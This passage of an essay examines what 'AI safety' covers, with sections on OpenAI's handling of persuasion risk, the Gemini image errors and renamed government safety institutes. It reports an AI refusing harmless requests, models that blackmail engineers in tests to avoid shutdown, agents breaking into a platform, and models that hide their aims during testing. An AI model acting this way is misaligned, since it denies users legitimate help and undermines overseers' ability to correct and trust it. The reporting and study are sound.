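The objection is stronger on the question of who has to act first. Under its own framework, Meta must keep a high-risk model from the public until it has evidence that the safeguards work. The framework is mostly voluntary and Meta judges the evidence itself, but the people who want to launch must provide that evidence. Under the DSA, TikTok could rate its own risk as medium, support the rating with figures that did not address the problem, and keep the feed running while regulators gathered evidence against it.

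Feeds are hard to test before launch, but that doesn't justify letting a platform leave a known problem in place afterwards. The Commission's case against X took about seventeen months from preliminary findings to a final decision. At that pace, a decision on TikTok's recommender would come in April 2028, when someone who was fourteen at the start of the investigation would be eighteen.

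## OpenAI's treatment of persuasion as a safety risk

OpenAI has changed its treatment of persuasion twice. It counted persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk in 2023, dropped it in April 2025, and in May 2026 included "harmful manipulation" in a separate document written to meet new laws. These changes offer more evidence about why a company revises its list of severe risks than Meta's frontier safety framework does, since that framework has never covered Meta's feeds. As with political feeds, the worry is that software will change what large numbers of people believe. But here a general-purpose model does the persuading, so a company can't exclude the risk by arguing that the technology is too simple.

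### Four levels of persuasion

In December 2023 OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for catastrophic risks. It tracked four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but that a model could produce content as persuasive as its abilities allow with almost none.

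| Level | How persuasive the model's output is | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible effect, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like a typical newspaper opinion piece, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help to biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
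| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets |

OpenAI committed to releasing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was medium or lower. In principle, the company would hold back a model that was too persuasive, just as it would one that was too helpful to bioweapon makers. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories.

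The limit was vague because OpenAI did not explain what a "country-wide change agent" is. The term could mean a president or a pop star, and it is hard to imagine an experiment that compares a chatbot with either. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative and said it would refine them.

### Why persuasion came off the list

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI now requires a tracked risk to be "plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable". These criteria closely resemble Meta's four tests, and OpenAI credits Meta in a footnote. The main addition is "measurable", which means OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for harm.

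OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criterion they failed. It was most likely severity, because the same sentence refers to the company's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions. A foreign government could swing an election without causing either. Persuasion might still meet the definition if it incited a massacre, but OpenAI would then need a plausible account of how a model's words led to the killing. Such a link is difficult to establish even between Facebook and the killings in Myanmar.

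The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, suspects a different criterion, that the harm must be instantaneous or irremediable. thezvi accepts that it makes some sense to leave out harms that people can deal with once they appear. But a very persuasive AI could talk people out of dealing with the harm, and even convince them that it was not very persuasive. This argument is strongest for the old critical level and much weaker for a chatbot that writes good opinion pieces.

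Persuasion could plausibly count as a "net new" risk even though propaganda is ancient, because OpenAI asks whether existing tools could produce the same outcome at the same scale and cost. In 2023 it was concerned that models would make skilled persuasion almost free.

OpenAI also created a list of "research categories" for dangers that do not yet meet the criteria but deserve more study. It moved nuclear weapons there but not persuasion, although parts of the old persuasion category survived under other names. The 2023 version had counted tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker) as tests of persuasion. In 2025 social engineering became part of research on long-range autonomy, and deception became part of research on models that undermine their safeguards. OpenAI therefore removed the danger to public opinion from the framework but kept studying,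 within it, how a model might fool its overseers or the victim of a cyberattack.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) left the risk of persuasion to be handled through the Model Spec, limits on using OpenAI's products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence campaigns. The company also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws on tracing the origin of online content. Tracing can show that a photograph came from an AI system, but it does little for someone who already knows they are talking to a chatbot.

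These measures may well prevent some harm, but they don't set a level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would have to hold back a model. Nine days after the change, OpenAI began releasing the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The old persuasion tests would probably have missed that fault, since flattery mostly means agreeing with what people already think.

### Whether anyone can test persuasion before release

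Reactions were mixed. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation offering tools against AI-manipulated media. He called the downgrade a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous to particular people, such as children or those under authoritarian governments. A definition that starts at thousands of casualties largely excludes such harms.

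An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to speak, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was defensible. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. The risk is ambiguous because persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, though a model that can do this can presumably also spread them. OpenAI can train a model to refuse to give instructions for making nerve gas, but it can hardly stop a model from being persuasive without making it worse at explaining things.

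Persuasion is also harder to test than a model's ability to help with weapons. A biologist can check whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen are correct, but testing persuasion requires volunteers and a subject to argue about, and a result for tax policy may not hold for vaccines. Even a precise result would not show who will use the model, on whom and how often.

Still, researchers can measure how persuasive a model is. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. OpenAI's medium level in 2023 was a conversation with a randomly chosen person. Most people are worse at arguing than a debate champion, so the AI in this study seems to have exceeded that level. Nobody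 can say whether it reached the high level, because nobody knows how to recognise a country-wide change agent. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a model this persuasive had reached the high level before releasing it.

OpenAI still relies on tests of biological knowledge, even though they don't predict whether anyone will build a weapon. Tests of persuasive skill similarly don't predict what will happen to an election. The difficulty of forecasting the eventual harm is a reason to be modest about the results, but a weak reason to stop testing.

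The way a model persuades also affects how much it changes people's views. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation.

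This is reassuring about one version of the worry, that an assistant slowly changes people's politics while helping them with other things. By comparison, Gauthier and colleagues found that about seven weeks of X's ranked feed made people who had previously used the chronological feed 5.6 percentage points more likely to hold one conservative opinion. The comparison is loose because the two experiments asked about different subjects, and the 5.6-point result came from one of several questions. But it doesn't support the idea that a chatbot must be more dangerous than a feed because it can talk.

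A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. Suppose a country is voting on whether to ban bicycles from main roads, and the experimental effects hold there. A campaign that gets 2% of voters to have one open conversation with its chatbot would move overall opinion by 0.42 points (0.02 × 21). To achieve the same shift covertly, it would have to reach 42% of voters and keep arguing for eight weeks. Few campaigns could do that, but the company behind a popular chatbot might, and so might a government or hackers who gained control of it.

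OpenAI's investigators have a reasonable chance of catching the open campaign, because it would have to run many similar conversations through the company's service. A bias in the model itself would be much harder to spot, because no user would have broken a rule. If OpenAI publishes a model's weights, other people can also run it on their own computers, where the investigators can't monitor its use.

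### The return of manipulation in 2026

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices match legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior", including election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion.

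The category almost certainly comes from Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists the same four risks as OpenAI, while California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention manipulation. Goldman and Kahn reported in April 2025 that a draft of the code had made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, which dismayed some members of the European Parliament. But the final code, published that July, listed harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

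OpenAI treats harmful manipulation differently from the other three risks. It describes three tiers of capability, with examples, for each of those risks, but gives harmful manipulation only a short paragraph with no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of the other risks but is still developing a way to assess this one. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing models beforehand.

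The missing tiers matter because OpenAI reviews the tiers in each category when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. In 2023 it had at least written down, though vaguely, what level of persuasiveness was too high. The immaturity of the subject doesn't fully explain the gap, because OpenAI published tiers for loss of control even though it calls most of them exploratory.

The Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI calls it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework because its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and because there was early evidence that an upcoming model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and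 security, and OpenAI did not mention bringing persuasion back.

### Where other companies put it

In September 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI by adding harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). It set a warning level for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm "at severe scale". The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that it would keep studying how to measure the risk. Google DeepMind thus looks for manipulation as a capability of the model, while OpenAI looks mainly for misuse once the model is in use.

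Anthropic, which makes Claude, also recognised in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that highly persuasive models could be risky. It left them out of its commitments because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. This reason is more candid than OpenAI's unspecified criterion, and it is easier to hold Anthropic to, because it would no longer apply once researchers understood persuasion better.

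Outside assessors also have to classify such risks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes an AI Safety Index that grades companies separately on current harms and existential safety, meaning their plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a D for existential safety, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better on current harms. Separate grades prevent a good result in one area from hiding a poor result in the other. But persuasion doesn't fit neatly under either heading, since a model that misleads voters today may also make it harder for a society to control a more capable one later.

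### What the public record can explain

*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected the top 25 results for each company, 75 documents in all. The collection, which they finished by July 2025, contains blog posts, help pages and opinion pieces. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the language of a text builds authority and what the text leaves out. Two of them developed labels for the subjects and rhetorical techniques they found, and one then applied the labels to every document.

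They found that companies write a great deal about responsibility and divide it among themselves, users, governments and civil society. The companies are much less clear about accountability, meaning the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened. For example, Google wants governments to be cautious about changing the rules on AI liability, and Anthropic wants regulation to be as "surgical" as possible. The companies also often compare their safety work with that of nuclear power stations and aircraft makers. Those industries worry mostly about accidents that everyone would notice, so they are an odd model for dealing with gradual changes in what people believe.

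OpenAI's explanation for removing persuasion fits the pattern De and colleagues describe. OpenAI makes users responsible for obeying the rules on political campaigning, lawmakers for passing laws on the origins of content, and society for finding wider solutions. It promises to investigate misuse, but does not explain what it would owe anyone if one of its models distorted an election.

The study has limits, most of which De and colleagues acknowledge. They read only public documents, so a company might handle a risk carefully internally but describe it badly, or the reverse. Their interpretations depend partly on their own views, and they do not claim that the results apply to other companies. They also relied on Google's search engine to select the sample, including Google's own pages. Because they stopped collecting documents in July 2025, they could not compare how the companies wrote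 about manipulation before and after the European code.

Public documents also reveal little about why OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025. New evidence probably wasn't the reason, since OpenAI cited no finding that models had become less persuasive or that persuasion did less harm than it had feared. Difficulty measuring the risk is a more plausible reason. OpenAI had just made measurability a criterion, and a year later it argued openly that tests before release were not the best way to handle the risk. But by the time it dropped persuasion, it had been running such tests for more than a year, so measurement can't have been impossible.

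Etzioni's suspicion about revenue is harder to assess. GPT-4o came closer to the limit on persuasion than in any other category, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to remove it. But the 2025 version also allowed the company to release high-risk models with adequate safeguards, so it could have kept persuasion on the list without blocking its products. It would, however, have had to build safeguards against persuasion and show that they worked. We know that Zuckerberg put engagement ahead of a wider fix to Facebook's feed only because an employee's account of the discussion reached a newspaper. No similar account of OpenAI's decision on persuasion has become public.

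The law's influence in 2026 is much easier to establish. OpenAI said it wrote the new framework to explain its compliance, and the framework's four categories, which include manipulation, match those in the European code. OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework still left out persuasion at the time, even though the company had the same evidence about its models and the same commercial interests when it maintained both documents.

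## Google's Gemini images and the work of corporate safety teams

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it left the subject mostly to the people who write usage rules and investigate misuse. How much this matters depends partly on how those people's work differs from alignment research. Google's mistake with Gemini's images in February 2024 is a good test case, because it began as an attempt to reduce bias but looks a lot like an alignment failure.

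### What Google was trying to fix

At the start of that month, Google's chatbot Gemini began creating pictures of people. Google switched the feature off about three weeks later. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini had drawn Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and had apparently refused to draw white people. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024).

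Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president who oversaw Google's search and advertising businesses, gave the company's account in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to avoid the faults of earlier image generators, such as violent or sexually explicit pictures. It also wanted the feature to work well for users worldwide, who probably would not want every footballer or dog walker to have the same ethnicity. But if a request specified a kind of person or a historical setting, Gemini was supposed to follow the request.

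| Request | Who Google wanted in the picture | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Someone walking a dog | A range of people | Nothing, if the tuning worked |
| A white veterinarian with a dog | A white veterinarian | Gemini apparently refused some requests of this kind |
| Vikings | People who look like Vikings | Gemini showed a range of people |

Raghavan described two faults. The tuning for variety "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model also became far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

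### An instruction applied too widely

Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked, so the first fault could have arisen in at least two ways. Google may have told Gemini to show a range of people and forgotten to specify the exceptions. Or it may have trained the model on sensible examples, from which the model learned a broader rule than Google intended. Alignment researchers study both problems.

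Variety was also a proxy objective. It stood in for pictures that suited the people who asked for them, and it failed when someone asked for historical figures such as Vikings. In an invented test of 1,000 requests, 950 leave people's appearance open and 50 are historical. Before the tuning, the model satisfies users on 600 of the open requests and all 50 historical ones. Afterwards, it satisfies them on 900 open requests and no historical ones. The total rises from 650 to 900, so an engineer who looked only at the total would approve the change. Nobody outside Google knows which tests it ran, but OpenAI's good average results before it released the flattering update hid a fault in much the same way.

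The American government's account is less forgiving. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, mentions a major AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers, and attributes this to training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. The order does not name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links its example to cases involving Gemini and Meta's Imagine tool.

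It seems very unlikely that Google wanted historically false pictures. It chose to promote variety, but it is hard to see why it would want that variety in pictures of the German army of the 1940s. Gemini was therefore misaligned by the standard that Jha and colleagues call task reliability. If Google had wanted such pictures, Gemini would have been aligned with its developer, and the objection would be to Google's values. Someone who objects to the diversity goal itself is applying Jha and colleagues' wider standard, social judiciousness, and would still object if Gemini had depicted the Vikings accurately.

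### Why critics objected to the name

Two weeks after Raghavan's apology, Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that some people in the field did not want this sort of work to be called "AI safety". For most of the previous decade, that had been an informal term among a small group worried about catastrophes, and people who studied biased algorithms saw their field as separate. Once ChatGPT made AI a mass product, companies and officials began to use the term for almost any harm from software, including an image generator's choice of ethnicities.

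Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, told Albergotti that preventing extinction and making banks' loan decisions fair were different projects that needed different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wanted people to name the specific danger they meant, such as deepfakes. Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, thought the confusion was deliberate and helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

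Albergotti agreed with the critics and compared the situation to workplace safety, where the American agency that protects workers from injury does not also have to prevent discrimination, retrain people who lose their jobs or cut carbon emissions. He argued that no single organisation could handle every effect of AI, and that work on bioweapons would suffer if the public associated it with arguments about race.

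The argument about workload is sound, but it is a better argument for having several teams than for reserving the name "AI safety" for one of them. Hospitals have separate staff for infections and for falls, and call both patient safety. The political argument is stronger. According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, by mid-2024 Musk was leading an effort to make "AI safety" mean removing companies' limits on what their models could say. Once "AI safety" covers contested questions about speech, people who answer those questions differently can claim the term too.

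Yudkowsky also guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the term to end work on extinction, but Albergotti reported no evidence for this. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, gave Albergotti the opposite account, that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had worked on safe algorithms first and had always defined safety broadly.

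### From a written rule to an appeal

A team that deals with hate speech or misinformation, whatever it is called, starts with a written rule. If a platform bans posts that compare people to parasites because of who they are, someone has to decide whether the rule protects cyclists, who could choose to travel another way.

The team then asks reviewers to label whether each of several thousand posts breaks the rule. If two reviewers disagree about the cyclists, the rule was probably unclear, and the team rewrites it. Engineers use the labels to train a classifier, a model that scores each new post on how likely it is to break the rule. The team also chooses a threshold, and the platform removes any post that scores above it.

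In an invented example, users write a million posts, of which 10,000 break the rule.

| Threshold | Rule-breaking posts removed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 990 |
| Low | 9,000 | 19,800 |

Lowering the threshold catches another 3,000 bad posts but removes another 18,810 harmless ones. At the low threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only 2% of harmless posts, but harmless posts outnumber bad ones 99 to 1. No threshold avoids both kinds of error, so the team has to decide how many harmless posts it is willing to remove to catch a bad one.

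People can appeal when the classifier removes their posts, and the reviewers' decisions can become new labels. Nobody appeals when the classifier misses a harmful post, so a careful team also checks samples of the posts the classifier left up. A team concerned with bias would compare errors between groups, for example to see whether the classifier removes harmless posts in one dialect more often than in another.

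Gemini's refusals resemble the errors of a classifier with a low threshold for refusing requests. Its inaccurate pictures of Vikings are a different kind of error, because a threshold doesn't determine how a Viking should look.

### From blackmail to better training

Alignment researchers usually begin with behaviour that nobody wanted. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers studied why the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down.

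They considered three explanations. Training meant to make the models helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded this behaviour. Training in other skills might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, so the models relied on what they had learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about rogue machines.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the misbehaviour was largely due to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations, while in the tests the model acted on its own with software tools. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about another AI. Misbehaviour fell during later training, which is hard to explain if that training caused it.

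They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted similar temptations. This lowered the model's average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% in tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

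The researchers then used quite different material, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This produced the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth as much text.

The last step was to test whether the improvement carried over to new situations. A model can learn to pass one test without changing much otherwise, and the test then no longer detects the remaining problem. On a broader automated audit, the model trained to give advice did better overall than those trained on imitations of the test. Anthropic had also seen the danger in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such imitations. It almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence.

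Parts of this work resemble content moderation. A model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's written standard, which the company calls Claude's constitution. Without that rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. Selecting good examples with a model that scores answers by human preferences gave worse results than using a model told exactly what to look for. The researchers think the first model had a poor idea of how an AI should behave in such situations, and human reviewers with a vague rule about parasites would have the same trouble.

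### Shared tools and different opponents

In the Stanford lecture *AI Safety Part I* (Stamos, 2026), Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos distinguishes four communities that use the term "AI safety": those working on alignment, fairness, trust and safety, and security against hackers. He thinks trust and safety staff have decades of experience with problems that the AI safety field is only now discovering.

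All four can use many of the same tools. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a company trains its model to produce the kind they prefer. This can make the model less likely to produce insults or instructions for making a bomb. Red-teaming means attacking a model before release to find its weaknesses. To red-team GPT-4, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts in subjects including nuclear weapons and disinformation. Classifiers can block hateful messages or questions about nerve gas, but they can also be too strict about either. Stamos notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind relaxed restrictions related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after finding that these restrictions blocked legitimate work.

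The most important difference is who might try to defeat the safeguards. Moderators' opponents are people, such as a spammer who misspells a slur to get it past the classifier. Alignment researchers also have to consider that the model may behave well only because it recognises a test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so the models could not have learned about it from the internet. Moderators have no reason to take this precaution with a spam classifier. The Gemini case involved neither kind of opponent, since people who ask for a picture of a Viking are usually not trying to get around a safeguard.

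Errors also differ in how easy they are to see, but this does not neatly separate alignment from work on bias. Anyone could spot the error in Gemini's images of Black Nazi soldiers, and users did so within weeks. A model that hid its aims during testing might reveal them only after someone had given it more power. But bias can also be hard to see. If a bank's software unfairly refuses loans to women, each applicant sees only her own refusal, and the pattern shows up only in statistics on thousands of applicants. A feed's effects on political hostility are even harder to see, as the experiments on Facebook and X showed.

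Some errors are easier to undo than others. Google turned off Gemini's images of people, and a platform can restore a post it wrongly removed. But nobody can recall a published model, and Stamos describes free tools that remove such a model's ability to refuse requests within minutes, without retraining, undoing the work of both content and alignment teams. A platform also can't do much for a candidate who lost an election because of a false story, even if it deletes the story the next day.

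By these measures, Gemini's images were an easy case of misalignment, because the fault was not hidden and the company could stop it at once. Alignment researchers worry most about faults that are hidden and cannot be stopped quickly. Engagement ranking falls in between, because a company can change it quickly but may not notice the damage for years.

### Who does the work

Companies divide this work in different ways. Anthropic says its Safeguards team includes specialists in policy, enforcement, data science and tracking malicious users. According to the company, the team writes the rules on how people may use Claude, tests for harmful answers, enforces the rules in real time and influences how models are trained. Anthropic publishes research such as that of Kutasov and colleagues separately, on its Alignment Science blog. Both groups therefore influence training, the stage at which Gemini's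 tuning went wrong.

Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety team in early 2024, according to a company spokesman quoted in Wired and cited by Albergotti. Google's frontier safety framework belongs to a different part of the company, Google DeepMind. The move may have helped the ethics specialists by bringing them closer to people who can enforce rules. It could also have left them with less time to question a product's design before launch. No public evidence links the move to the mistake with Gemini's images.

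In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and moved the remaining members to other research groups. Leike said publicly that safety had been given lower priority than products. He joined Anthropic and is one of Kutasov's co-authors.

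Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in March 2023, Platformer reported. The team had helped product designers apply the company's responsible AI principles. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes those principles and the rules based on them. Later that year, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team.

These changes affected work on both ethics and catastrophic risks, so a narrower definition of safety would not obviously have protected either. They don't prove that the companies did less of the work afterwards. If former members of the superalignment team kept the same projects in other groups, OpenAI may have lost little except a leader who could argue for computing power on their behalf. To judge whether the work shrank, outsiders would need to know how many people worked on each problem and whether they could delay a launch, which an organisation chart doesn't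 show.

### Governments rename their safety institutes

On 14 February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

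Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the scope of its AI Security Institute, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said the government had previously promised that the AI institute would tackle a wider range of harms. In a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, Kyle (2025) replied in effect that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, by funding technical and social remedies for discrimination and by working on the responsible use of AI.

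*AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a statement to Parliament, says the new name better reflects the priorities the team had always had. Nelson, who wanted a broad definition, had complained a year earlier that the British institute was narrowing safety to technical questions about future systems, which gives Kyle's claim some support. Under its new name, the institute's concerns still go beyond weapons and crime. Kyle's statement says that dangers may come from the models themselves, and the institute later helped to run the study in which AI out-persuaded debate champions. In May 2026 it agreed to share research with Australia's AI Safety Institute despite their different names, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

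The American change was sharper. Under President Biden, the US AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workers' skills. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* quotes his complaint that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre would study "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would also defend American companies against foreign rules.

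American policy still addresses bias, but it now does so through procurement and means something different by the word. The executive order that mentions the false pictures requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Suppliers can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's standing instructions. A British official who works on bias might try to stop a model from discriminating against a minority, while an American official might have to check that training to prevent such discrimination had not gone too far.

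According to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI. The American centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which asks for comments on one of the centre's drafts, already uses the new term.

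Albergotti argued that keeping technical work apart from contested social questions would protect it from politics. The American centre's experience casts doubt on this. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to the White House.

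## Proposals for what "AI safety" should cover

Governments have narrowed, replaced or dropped the term "AI safety" to suit their policies. Researchers have argued more carefully about what it should mean, and their proposals range from treating engagement-ranked feeds as central to the field to excluding them.

### All work that aims to reduce harm

The broadest proposal is *What Is AI Safety?*, in which the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They admit that many researchers don't use the term this way. They use a method called conceptual engineering, which asks which concept it would be best to have. They want a definition that explains what existing work has in common and that helps to reduce harm once people adopt it.

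They think a field restricted to future catastrophes would do badly on both counts. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and its methods apply to small harms as well as large ones. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to make a bomb because it learned from text containing both. They also reject restricting the field to safety engineering, which identifies hazards in a system, estimates how likely they are and reduces them. That restriction would exclude philosophical work on whether a very capable machine would seek power, as well as proposals to license large models.

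Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine a research community that chooses projects and experts only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. They argue that it would do better than communities that consider only catastrophes or accept only engineering methods, because those communities discard useful projects before comparing them. Work on extinction would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it would not.

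Under this definition, testing a lower weight for replies counts as AI safety work if the aim is to show people fewer insults, but not if the aim is to sell more adverts, even if insults also become rarer. Some questions about feeds fall outside the field altogether, such as what gives a private company the right to shape public debate. That is a question about legitimacy, and the company's power might be illegitimate even if it did no harm.

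*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) proposes a slightly narrower definition, in which safety covers only unintended harm to people, environments or institutions. Under this definition, the army's fake pages in Myanmar would be a security problem, and the ranking of their posts would be a safety problem. One could also argue that harm from Facebook's 2018 formula was no longer unintended once staff had explained what the formula rewarded. This would have the odd result that a company could move a problem out of AI safety by learning about it and not fixing it.

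Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison of communities is weaker than it looks, because they stipulate that the broad one chooses its projects well, which a broad name does not guarantee. A real committee might spend its whole budget on harms that are easy to measure, and a separate fund for rare disasters could then prevent more harm. They also conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, but this doesn't follow from the definition, since people with a common aim can still divide the work.

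### What safety meant to engineers

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) measure how far the meaning of "safety" has moved from its use in safety science, the discipline behind technical standards for cars and electronic control systems. In that field, a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and the acceptable level depends on what the system is for. Harm to health has usually meant death, bodily injury or severe psychological damage such as trauma.

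"Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the way words for harm tend to broaden in meaning. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression towards a weaker child. The term spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as online abuse, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as a single incident. Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" in AI has spread in both directions. The table applies this distinction to harms that people attribute to feeds.

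| Harm | Did safety science traditionally cover it? | How the meaning has spread |
|---|---|---|
| A mob kills people because of a false rumour | Yes | It has not |
| A teenager develops a severe eating disorder | Probably | It has not |
| Someone feels low after an hour of scrolling | No | To a milder harm |
| Voters trust elections less | No | To a new kind of harm |

Even when the potential harm is a killing or a severe illness, a safety engineer would call the feed unsafe only if the risk of that harm was unacceptable. Someone would have to decide how much risk the feed's benefits can justify.

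Fearnley and Habli think the wider meaning of "safety" helps people notice how harms interact and pushes developers to specify which harms they have dealt with. They do not argue for a return to the old meaning, but they warn that the word could become useless if everything is a safety issue. They count existential risk as creep too, so their paper does not help those who want to reserve the term for extinction.

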